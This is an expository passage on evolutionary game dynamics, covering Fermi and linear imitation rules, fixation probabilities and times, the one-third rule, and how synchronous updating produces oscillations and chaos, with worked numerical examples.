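A modeller may care more about how long coexistence lasts than about which strategy eventually wins. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, calculate this time for the Fermi process, local update and two versions of the Moran process without assuming weak selection. They treat the mixture as a long-lived state that ends when a rare run of events eliminates one strategy. The waiting time grows exponentially with N, and the exponent is the area under ln(T⁺/T⁻) between the mixture and the nearest state with only one strategy.

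For the Fermi rule, that logarithm is βΔπ. In the running example, the population most easily leaves the mixture at 25% A-users by losing A. The area under β(1 − 4x) from x = 0 to x = 0.25 is β/8, so the waiting time for this loss grows roughly as exp(βN/8). At β = 1, adding up the expected times for each step gives about 1,000 time units for 50 people and about 330,000 for 100. A simulation with 50 people might therefore show A dying out, while one with 100 people would look like the equation's stable mixture.

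Under the linear rule at full strength, which corresponds to β = 0.67 in this game, the exponent is 0.0850 per person, compared with 0.0833 under the Fermi rule. With 100 people, this difference has little effect on how long the mixture lasts. With 1,000 people, the mixture lasts about five times as long under the linear rule, though both times are extremely long.

A more common mistake is to estimate the waiting time by adding random noise to the infinite-population equation. Assaf and Mobilia show that this method, the Fokker-Planck approximation, becomes inaccurate when selection isn't weak. In the running game with β = 2, it gives an exponent of 0.217 per person instead of 0.25. For 100 people, this makes the exponential part of the waiting time 27 times too small. The approximation remains good for typical fluctuations around the mixture.

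### Weak selection and the one-third rule

When N times βΔπ is small, chance dominates and the details of the copying rule stop mattering for fixation probabilities. This condition is stricter than the one for the infinite-population equations, which requires only βΔπ to be small. With 1,000 people and βΔπ = 0.05, the Fermi equation is practically the replicator equation, yet selection still strongly affects fixation because a slight bias acts over a thousand steps.

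To first order in β, γ is 1 − βΔπ under the Fermi rule and under the linear rule with β = 2w. Substituting this into the formula for φ_1 shows that φ_1 exceeds the neutral value 1/N if the sum of (N − j)Δπ_j over all states j is positive. States with fewer A-users get more weight because they appear in more of the products. In a large population the weights are proportional to 1 − x, and the average share of A under those weights is 1/3. The payoff gap is linear in x, so its weighted average equals its value at x = 1/3. Selection therefore favours a single A-user if A would earn more than B in a population with one third A-users.

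Applied to games like the stag hunt, this gives the one-third rule, under which selection favours a newcomer's strategy if the threshold it must cross is below one third. The stag hunt's threshold is one half, so a lone cooperator takes over less often than a neutral newcomer would. The same calculation applies to the running game. When one third of the population uses A, B earns 1.33 and A earns 1, so a lone A-user is less likely to take over than a neutral newcomer, even though A does better than B while A is rare.

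*Universality of weak selection* proves that the one-third rule holds for every copying rule whose copying probability is positive and has a positive slope at equal payoffs. The rule 1/(1 + exp(−Δπ³)) has zero slope there, so the first- and second-order terms in β of the fixation probability vanish, and the sign of the third-order term determines whether weak selection favors fixation. In a large population, that term changes sign at a threshold of about 38% instead of one third.

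Pairwise copying rules matched at small payoff gaps agree to second order and differ from the third order on, where the cubic term in the linear rule's odds appears. The Moran process gives the same first-order result once β is rescaled, but its second-order term also depends on the curvature of the function that turns payoff into fitness. With fitness 1 + βπ, that term contains the payoffs themselves and not just the gaps between them. With fitness exp(βπ), this dependence on the payoffs themselves cancels.

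Fixation times are less universal. Altrock and Traulsen find that, to first order, the average time a successful newcomer takes to spread through the population depends on the payoffs only through the slope of the gap, u, under both the Fermi and Moran processes, but that it depends on population size differently in the two processes. For general copying rules, *Universality of weak selection* finds that the second-order term depends on the curvature of the copying function, so no rescaling of β makes all rules agree. The Fermi and linear functions both have zero curvature and a copying probability of one half at equal payoffs, so their average times agree to second order.

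Both rules also show stochastic slowdown. When selection is weak, a strategy that is always better, but whose advantage shrinks as it spreads, can take longer to take over the population than a neutral one. When such a strategy does take over, its progress is slower near the end, where its advantage is smallest.

### The one fitness-based process that matches Fermi copying

Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, find essentially one pair of Moran and pairwise-comparison processes that gives a single newcomer the same fixation probability in every game and at every selection intensity. Papers nevertheless often treat the Moran process as interchangeable with the Fermi rule.

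In the fitness-based process, an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to f(βπ), and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. The ratio of downward to upward steps is f(βπ_B)/f(βπ_A). In the copying process, the ratio is g(−βΔπ)/g(βΔπ), where Δπ = π_A − π_B. The fixation probabilities therefore agree if, for all x and y,

f(x)/f(y) = g(x − y)/g(y − x).

This condition is also necessary. The fixation probabilities must match for every game, including those in which both payoffs are constant. In such a game, γ is the same in every state and φ_1 = 1/(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^{N−1}). The denominator strictly increases with γ, so two processes with equal fixation probabilities must have equal γ. Because the payoffs and β can take any values, the condition must hold for every x and y.

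The right-hand side depends only on the difference x − y, so the left-hand side must as well. Letting y approach x gives f′(x)/f(x) = 2g′(0)/g(0), which is a constant λ, so f(x) = f(0)exp(λx). Setting y = 0 then gives g(x)/g(−x) = exp(λx). If g(x) + g(−x) = 1 also holds, the copying function g must be the Fermi function.

That assumption says that when two people with different strategies meet, the probability that the first copies the second and the probability that the second copies the first add up to 1. Without it, the copying functions that qualify are the Fermi function multiplied by any symmetric function of the payoff gap, as long as the result is still a probability that increases with the gap. The extra factor changes how often people switch but not the ratio of switches in the two directions.

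No fitness-based process has the same fixation probabilities as the linear copying rule, and no copying rule based only on payoff differences matches those of the popular fitness function 1 + βπ. Copying rules that use the two payoffs separately can match the fixation probabilities for any fitness function f, by setting the copying probability to f(role model)/(f(role model) + f(self)). Hauert and McAvoy derive the Fermi rule this way, using exponential fitness.

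Fermi copying and the Moran process with exponential fitness give the same fixation probabilities, but not the same speed of change. The difference T⁺ − T⁻, which sets that speed in a large population, includes the average fitness under the Moran process but not under the Fermi rule. Wu and colleagues show that no two processes, one of each kind, can have the same difference in all states of all games. A modeller can therefore replace Fermi copying with an exponential-fitness Moran process to study fixation probabilities, but not to study how long fixation takes.

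The uniqueness also depends on the assumption that death is random. Altrock and Traulsen (2009), in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, introduce a process in which fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce and less fit individuals more likely to die, with exponential fitness in both steps. Its γ is exp(−2βΔπ), so it has the fixation probabilities of the Fermi rule at twice the selection intensity. At infinite β, unlike under the Fermi rule, every event changes the population, so the timing of change is deterministic as well as its direction.

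### Rankings that change with β

Many studies assume that mutation is very rare. A new strategy then either takes over or dies out before the next mutation occurs, so the population jumps between states in which everybody uses the same strategy. The fixation probabilities give the rates of these jumps, which can be used to calculate the fraction of time the population spends in each state. Studies often do this calculation for weak selection and report which strategy is most common.

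With two strategies and games between pairs, which strategy is more common doesn't depend on β or on which increasing copying function is used. A is more common if the product of all the γ is below 1. Because the payoff gap is linear in j, the gaps at j and N − j have the same sum for every j. If this sum is positive, A's payoff advantage in one state of each pair is larger than any disadvantage in the other. An increasing copying function then gives A better odds in the first state than it gives B in the second, so the product of the γ over each pair is below 1. So the Fermi and linear rules always favor the same strategy, although the margin can differ.

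In games played in groups, the gap is no longer linear and this argument fails. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013) compares the Fermi function with a rescaled error function, whose graph has almost the same S-shape, in a game with two strategies and three players. The order found at weak selection holds at every β under the Fermi rule but reverses as β rises with the error function. The Fermi rule preserves the order because the logarithm of the odds is exactly proportional to the gap, so the sum of the gaps over all states determines the order and β only multiplies that sum.

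The linear rule lacks this property too. Suppose that in a three-player game, A earns 0.34 more than B if at least one of the other two players uses A, but 0.66 less if both use B. Averaged over all population states, A is ahead by 0.34 − 1/3, or about 0.007, so in a large population A is the more common strategy under the Fermi rule at every β. Under the linear rule, the odds grow faster than the gap, so B's few large leads can outweigh A's many small ones, and B becomes more common once w is above about 0.66. At weak selection, the two rules agree.

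With three strategies, the ranking can change with selection intensity even under the Fermi rule. Wu, García and colleagues illustrate this with a public goods game played by contributors, defectors and people who contribute and also pay to punish defectors. Punishers are the most common at weak selection, but defectors overtake them at moderate selection, with both exponential and linear fitness. They also prove that, for any smooth and strictly increasing copying function, any chosen β and a large enough population, there is a three-strategy game in which two strategies change places at that β. In this game, all three strategies are equally common both at β = 0 and as β goes to infinity, so checking only those extremes would miss the change.

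When Wu and colleagues drew payoffs for three-strategy games at random and applied the Fermi rule, the ranking of strategies changed at least once as selection grew stronger in about a quarter of the games. This share rose quickly with the number of strategies. The ranking can change because at weak selection a strategy's rank depends on the sum of its comparisons with all the others, so a large advantage over one rival can make up for a small disadvantage against another. At strong selection, the population nearly always moves towards the winner of each pairwise contest, and the size of the advantage matters much less.

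*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) studies whether free, non-binding messages help people cooperate, using a copying rule with selection intensity s and rare mutation. In a well-mixed finite population, the messages sustain cooperation only if selection is weak, so a study that reported results only for s = 0.1 would reach a different conclusion from one that reported results for s = 1.

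### Rock-paper-scissors and the critical population size

In rock-paper-scissors, chance pushes a finite population outwards, towards the loss of one strategy. If solutions of the replicator equation spiral inwards, selection pushes the other way, and the population size N determines which effect is stronger. Claussen and Traulsen calculate the N at which the two effects balance in the symmetric game, where a win has payoff 1 and a loss has payoff −s. They use the product of the three strategies' shares, which is largest when the strategies are equally common, and calculate its average change per event over all population states.

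For the linear rule, with copying probability (1 + wΔπ)/2, the average outward push from chance is 1/(20N²) and the average inward push from selection is w(1 − s)/(420N). They balance at

N_c = 21/(w(1 − s)).

For a linearised Moran process, the critical size is 2 + 42/(w(1 − s)), and the numerical curve for the Fermi process matches the linearised Moran curve to within the thickness of the line. With w = 0.45 and s = 0.8, the critical size is 233 people under the linear rule and about 470 under the linearised Moran and Fermi rules. The Fermi rule appears to need about twice as many people as the linear rule to keep all three strategies.

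Nearly all of this difference comes from how the two rules scale the selection intensity. Claussen and Traulsen use w for the intensity in both formulas, but the rules match when β = 2w, so the Fermi rule selects half as strongly at the same w. Chance is equally strong under both rules, since people switch with probability 1/2 at equal payoffs either way. Doubling the Fermi intensity to 0.9 lowers its critical population size to about 240. The remaining difference of about 4% arises because tanh levels off, which weakens the inward push where payoff gaps are large.

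The critical size is an equally weighted average over all population states, so it doesn't guarantee that every large population keeps all its strategies. In the lopsided game, the boundary cycle attracts under the Fermi rule when β is above 0.44, and a population that starts near the edge then moves outwards, however large it is.

The Fermi and linear rules also agree in a cyclic game between two populations. Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, analyses Richard Dawkins's "battle of the sexes", the game between males and females mentioned earlier. The replicator equation gives closed loops in this game, so selection doesn't counteract chance. Under any rule that compares the payoffs of two individuals, the average drift is outwards at every population size. Under the Moran process, the drift turns inwards in large populations, because individuals compete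 with their population's average fitness and the response to that average is nonlinear.

### A ceiling on cooperation under imitation

In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove a limit on cooperation that holds for the Fermi rule at every selection intensity. It applies to finite populations whose members choose between cooperating and defecting and may all have different payoffs. If every defector earns more than every cooperator in every state containing both actions, and mutation favours neither action, the long-run average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half.

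The proof compares the real process with a neutral one in which everybody earns the same. In any mixed state, giving everybody the payoff of the worst-off defector raises every cooperator's payoff and no defector's, so a switch to cooperating becomes more likely and a switch to defecting less likely. The real process is therefore no more favourable to cooperation at any step than the neutral one. In the neutral process, a population that starts with more cooperators also tends to have more later, so these one-step comparisons carry over to the long run. Swapping the labels of the two actions changes nothing in the neutral process, so its average share of cooperators is exactly one half.

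Foster and colleagues show that the Moran process also meets the theorem's conditions. The linear rule does too, since its copying probability rises with the role model's payoff, falls with one's own and is one half when the two are equal. The theorem thus distinguishes imitation from other ways of learning but gives no basis for choosing among imitation formulas.

One half is also only an upper limit on the cooperator share. When everyone in a public goods game belongs to the same group, they all receive the same amount from the shared pot. If contributing costs 1, a defector therefore always earns 1 more than a cooperator, whatever the multiplier r. With eight people and very rare mutation, the Fermi rule gives a cooperator share of 1/(1 + exp(7β)), which is 33% at β = 0.1 and 0.09% at β = 1.

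When r is larger than the number of people in the group, each person gets back more than they put in, so contributing raises their own payoff whatever the others do. Imitators still defect, because they compare themselves with defectors, who receive the same share of the pot without contributing. Foster and colleagues swept parameters for groups of two to eight people, and none of the 28,000 combinations for the Fermi rule had more than 50% cooperators.

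Under introspection dynamics, in which people apply the Fermi formula to their own options, contribution exceeded 50% in 90% of the parameter combinations with r above the group size. With eight people, r = 12 and β = 1, switching to contributing raises a person's own payoff by 0.5, and about 62% contribute in the long run without mutation. When people imitate one another instead, the same formula, game and β give 0.09% contribution.

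## Updating everyone at the same time

The equations so far describe people who reconsider one at a time, so payoffs shift only slightly after each switch. Many simulations instead work in rounds, calculating everyone's payoff, letting everyone choose whether to copy somebody, and then changing all the strategies together. Because everyone responds to payoffs calculated before anyone in that round has switched, the population can jump past a rest point.

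### The two maps

Let δ be the length of a step, in units of time in which each person reconsiders once on average. In an infinite population, one step takes the share of A-users from x to

replicator map: x + δx(1 − x)Δπ

Fermi map: x + δx(1 − x) tanh(βΔπ/2).

A map is a formula that turns the state at one step into the state at the next. As δ shrinks to zero, these two maps become the replicator and Fermi equations. If δ is at most 1, it is also the fraction of people who reconsider in each round, so at δ = 1 everyone does. A program that solves the continuous equations numerically by Euler's method with time step δ uses the same formulas. A plot labelled "replicator equation" can therefore contain the errors described here.

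The Fermi map keeps the share of A-users, x, between 0 and 1 when δ is at most 1. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, each step changes x by less than x(1 − x), which is smaller than both the share of A-users and the share of B-users. The replicator map can leave this range because the payoff gap can be any size. In the running game, where Δπ = 1 − 4x, a step of δ = 2 changes the share of A-users from 62.5% to −7.8%. In this game, some starting shares lead outside the range whenever δ is above 16/9 (about 1.78).

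No individual rule could produce that step. If people copy a better strategy with probability δ times the payoff gap, and the gap can be as large as 3, then any δ above 1/3 can give a probability above 1. The linear imitation rule avoids this by dividing the gap by its largest possible value. When everybody updates at once under this rule at full strength, the running game follows the replicator map with δ = 1/3.

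### The stability limit

Near a rest point x\*, each step multiplies a small deviation by the slope of the map. Writing |s| for the size of the slope of Δπ at x\*, the multiplier is

replicator map: 1 − δx\*(1 − x\*)|s|

Fermi map: 1 − δ(β/2)x\*(1 − x\*)|s|.

If the multiplier is between 0 and 1, the population approaches the rest point from one side. Between −1 and 0, it overshoots at every step, but by less each time. Below −1 the overshoots grow. A stable mixture in continuous time therefore stays stable under the replicator map if δ < 2/(x\*(1 − x\*)|s|), and under the Fermi map if

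β < 4/(δx\*(1 − x\*)|s|).

In the running game, x\*(1 − x\*)|s| is 0.1875 × 4 = 0.75. The limit for the replicator map is δ = 8/3, which is larger than the step length at which shares start to leave the range. For the Fermi map with δ = 1, the limit is β = 16/3, or about 5.3.

The limit is simple for any two-strategy game between pairs that has a stable mixture. Suppose A earns a more than B when everyone else uses B, and B earns b more than A when everyone else uses A. Then x\*(1 − x\*)|s| equals ab/(a + b). When everyone updates at once, the Fermi limit for β times the larger of a and b is 4 × (1 + larger ÷ smaller), which is at least 8. The laboratory estimates of this product are 1.5 and 1.9, so an oscillation of this kind normally means the modeller has chosen much stronger selection than people have shown.

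The linear rule can't reach the limit in these games. Its multiplier is 1 minus a fraction whose numerator is the smaller lead and whose denominator is at least a + b, so the multiplier is never below 1/2. The population therefore approaches the mixture without overshooting, even if everybody updates at once. Under the Fermi rule, the population can oscillate because β has no upper bound.

In two-strategy games without a stable mixture, synchronous updating under the Fermi rule changes only how fast the strategy shares move. In a prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperators drops at every step but can't fall below zero. In a stag hunt, a population above the threshold moves further above it.

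### From two values to an irregular path

In this example, everyone in the running game updates at once, with β = 6 and 30% A-users at the start. The payoff gap is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and tanh(3 × −0.2) is −0.537. Multiplying by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 gives a change of −0.113, so the next share is 18.7%, which is past 25%. A's payoff is now 0.251 higher, and the same calculation gives a next share of 28.4%. The table continues this path and compares it with two other values of β.

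| Step | β = 4 | β = 6 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 18.7% | 16.1% |
| 2 | 26.0% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 20.5% | 18.9% |
| 4 | 25.3% | 28.5% | 30.4% |
| 5 | 24.9% | 20.4% | 15.6% |
| Long run | 25% | alternates between 28.6% and 20.3% | repeats 30.6%, 15.4%, 27.3%, 20.3% |

At β = 6, the two values average 24.5%, so long-run averages alone would barely reveal the oscillation. Saving only every tenth step would hide it completely, and the population would appear steady at either 28.6% or 20.3%, depending on when recording began.

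At β = 8, the path looks irregular at first but settles into a cycle of four states. At β = 10, it doesn't settle as quickly. Starting from 24.36%, the share of A-users goes to 26.7%, 20.3%, 32.2%, 12.7%, 23.6%, 28.5%, 16.2%, 29.0%, 15.4%, 27.8% and 17.5%. Under the Fermi equation, with the same β and starting point, the share would rise smoothly to 25%.

These cycles come from the step size, unlike the limit cycles of three-strategy games, which exist in continuous time.

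### What the theorems on chaos cover

A map is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke if there is an uncountable set of starting states such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and then separate again, infinitely often. A continuous map of a single share is chaotic in this sense if it has a cycle whose length is an odd number greater than 1. Such a cycle exists if, on some path, the share is above its starting value after one step but below it after some odd number of steps, or the other way round. The path at β = 10 meets this condition, since the share starts at 24.36%, is 26.7% after one step and is 23.6% after five.

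Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, found chaos numerically in the replicator map with δ = 1. They fixed the payoffs for mutual cooperation at 1 and mutual defection at 0, and varied T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S, the payoff for cooperating against a defector. Most studies keep T between 0 and 2 and S between −1 and 1, where the map always settles at a fixed point. Cycles and chaos appear for larger payoffs. Along the line T = S, the formula above gives a loss of stability at T = S = 4.56. In some games the shares went below 0 or above 1. Vilone and colleagues call these paths unphysical, but note that they can still make it impossible to predict which strategy takes over.

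Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, prove results for three maps that all become the replicator equation as δ goes to zero. Their game has two strategies, each of which does better when it is rare.

| What happens in a step | New share of A | Behaviour as δ grows |
|---|---|---|
| People have offspring in proportion to 1 + δ × payoff | x(1 + δπ_A)/(1 + δπ_avg) | always converges to the mixture |
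| People copy better strategies in proportion to the gap | the replicator map | depends on the position of the mixture |
| Shares grow by a factor exp(δ × payoff), then a rescaling makes them add up to 1 | x exp(δπ_A)/[x exp(δπ_A) + (1 − x)exp(δπ_B)] | loses stability, then becomes chaotic unless the mixture is at 1/2 |

The offspring model converges because a longer step also increases the average growth that the model divides by. In the running game, each step multiplies a small deviation from 25% by about 1 − 0.75δ/(1 + δ), which stays above 0.25 for every δ.

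For the replicator map, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos consider only steps short enough to keep shares between 0 and 1. If the mixture is below 1/3 or above 2/3, as in the running game, every population that starts with both strategies converges. Between 1/3 and 2/3, long steps make the mixture unstable, and between about 0.444 and 0.556, the longest steps produce chaos. Steps long enough to destabilize the mixture cannot occur when each person meets one role model per round, because the linear rule never reaches the stability limit.

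The exponential model, which comes from machine learning, is closely related to the Fermi rule. If everyone copies somebody drawn from the whole population with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), the result is the exponential map with δ = β. The Fermi rule applies the same weights to just two people, the copier and the role model. In the running game, the exponential map loses stability at β = 8/3, half the Fermi limit, because it responds twice as strongly to small payoff gaps. *Shift maps and statistical invariants for some dynamical systems* (2026) also proves that this map has a chaotic set for some parameters in a version of the hawk-dove game.

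None of the three maps is the Fermi map. *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) comes closer because it studies imitation rules in general. Besides the share factor that makes a rule imitative, its definition requires that copying rates vary smoothly enough with the population state and that strategies with higher payoffs have higher net copying rates. The Fermi rule meets both conditions because its net rate is tanh(βΔπ/2), which is smooth and increases with the payoff gap Δπ.

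Bielawski and colleagues write that unpredictability "is encoded in any imitative revision protocol", but their general theorem is narrower. It requires the mixture to be at exactly 1/2 and the copying rates to be symmetric around it. The map is then chaotic for some sufficiently large δ. The Fermi rule meets the symmetry condition because the probabilities of copying across a payoff gap and across its opposite add up to 1. However, the proof uses a step so long that a population with less than half A-users jumps to 100% A-users. Under the Fermi map this requires a δ above 2, but everyone already reconsiders at δ = 1, so the theorem covers the Fermi formula but not an ordinary simulation of the Fermi rule. Their other chaos theorems cover rules built for the purpose and altered versions of proportional imitation.

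The odd-step test also shows chaos under Fermi updating, with a large β in place of a large δ. When β is very large and everyone updates at once, a share x above the rest point falls to about x² in one step, because every A-user who looks at a B-user switches. A share below the rest point rises to about 2x − x². At β = 100 in the running game, an A-share of 24.945% moves to 27.0%, then 7.3%, then 14.1%. The share is above its starting value after one step and below it after three, so the map is chaotic.

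The same argument shows that synchronous Fermi updating is chaotic at high enough β in every two-strategy game with a stable mixture x\*. Some starting share just below x\* jumps to a share y just above it. Two steps after that, the population is at about 2y² − y⁴, which is below x\* if x\* is less than 0.618. If x\* is larger, swapping the names of the strategies replaces it with 1 − x\*, which is less than 0.618.

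A typical simulation may show no chaos even where chaos has been proven. Bielawski and colleagues point out that the set of chaotic starting states can be so small that nearly every population still converges. In one of their examples, which has a mixture at 25% and uses an altered form of proportional imitation, some populations settle at the mixture while others stay on an irregular path when δ is within a narrow range.

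### Less room for error with three strategies

With three strategies, a population can circle a rest point even in continuous time. A synchronous step then moves the population in a straight line while the continuous path curves inward, so each step ends slightly too far out.

In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, the replicator and Fermi equations both give closed loops, but their discrete-time maps spiral outward for every δ above 0. Near equal shares, each step of the Fermi map multiplies the distance from the centre by √(1 + (δβ)²/12). When everyone updates at once (δ = 1) and β = 2, the distance grows by about 15% per step. Traulsen and Hauert warn about this outward spiral as a numerical error, but in a synchronous simulation it is part of the model.

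In the lopsided game, a deviation from the stable mixture shrinks by only 8.5% per loop, and the outward error can easily exceed that. The mixture is stable under the Fermi map only if δβ is below about 0.10, so at β = 2 no more than 5% of the population can update in each step without making it unstable. The laboratory estimates correspond to a β between 0.3 and 0.38 in this game, where updating more than about a third of the population at once makes the mixture unstable. The replicator map has the same problem when δ is above 0.05, though a modeller who sees strategies heading for extinction in such a simulation could easily blame the Fermi rule.

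### Is it the step or the rule?

The most direct way to test whether step size causes an oscillation is to let fewer people update in each round and leave everything else unchanged. If the oscillation disappears, the step size caused it. The running game settles at 25% if fewer than 89% of people reconsider per step at β = 6, or fewer than 53% at β = 10. With half the population updating at β = 6, a start at 30% leads to 24.4% and then 25.1%. A difference that remains as δ approaches zero comes from the rules or from one of the other causes described earlier, such as payoffs based on too few encounters.

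*Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* (2008) describes a way to vary how many people update at once. Each "microstep" updates n randomly chosen people out of N, and N/n microsteps count as one round. Setting n = N makes updating fully synchronous, and n = 1 updates one person at a time. The study mainly uses n/N = 0.01. Runs with different n should be compared after equal numbers of rounds, because each person updates once per round on average. After equal numbers of microsteps, runs could differ only because people in one had updated fewer times.

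Updating one person at a time makes δ equal to 1/N, so the step error shrinks as the population grows. *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (2026) proves a long-run version of this for people who copy the highest earner. In a large population, the discrete process spends nearly all its time close to states that the continuous dynamics keeps returning to. In a small population, rerunning a model with one-at-a-time updating introduces more chance effects, which can obscure the comparison. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) uses synchronous pairwise comparison for its main results, then repeats the model with one individual updating at a time. In the repeat, almost all the games were resolved with 1,000 individuals, but some were not with 100.

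Synchronous updating can also change the outcome without overshooting. In *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations* (2010), individuals can choose a different strategy against each opponent. If half the choices are cooperative at the start, cooperation takes over a large population under synchronous updating, but only survives at the initial level of mutual cooperation under asynchronous updating. This is because two individuals who defect against each other can both switch to cooperating in the same round, but not if they update one after the other. No formula based on β would predict this effect, but it shows up in the rerun with smaller steps.

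A dependence on step size is an error only if the system being modelled has no rounds. *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* argues that a simulation of a system without a global clock should update people asynchronously, and shows on a 99 × 99 grid that synchronous and asynchronous updating lead to different histories. But some systems do have rounds. In the 2010 laboratory experiment, all the students chose at the same time, and Bielawski and colleagues mention companies that revise their policies together after annual reports. For such systems, δ belongs in the model, and a fair comparison gives both rules the same δ and matches them at small payoff gaps. In the running game, the matched β is at most 0.67, far below the 5.3 at which synchronous Fermi updating starts to oscillate.
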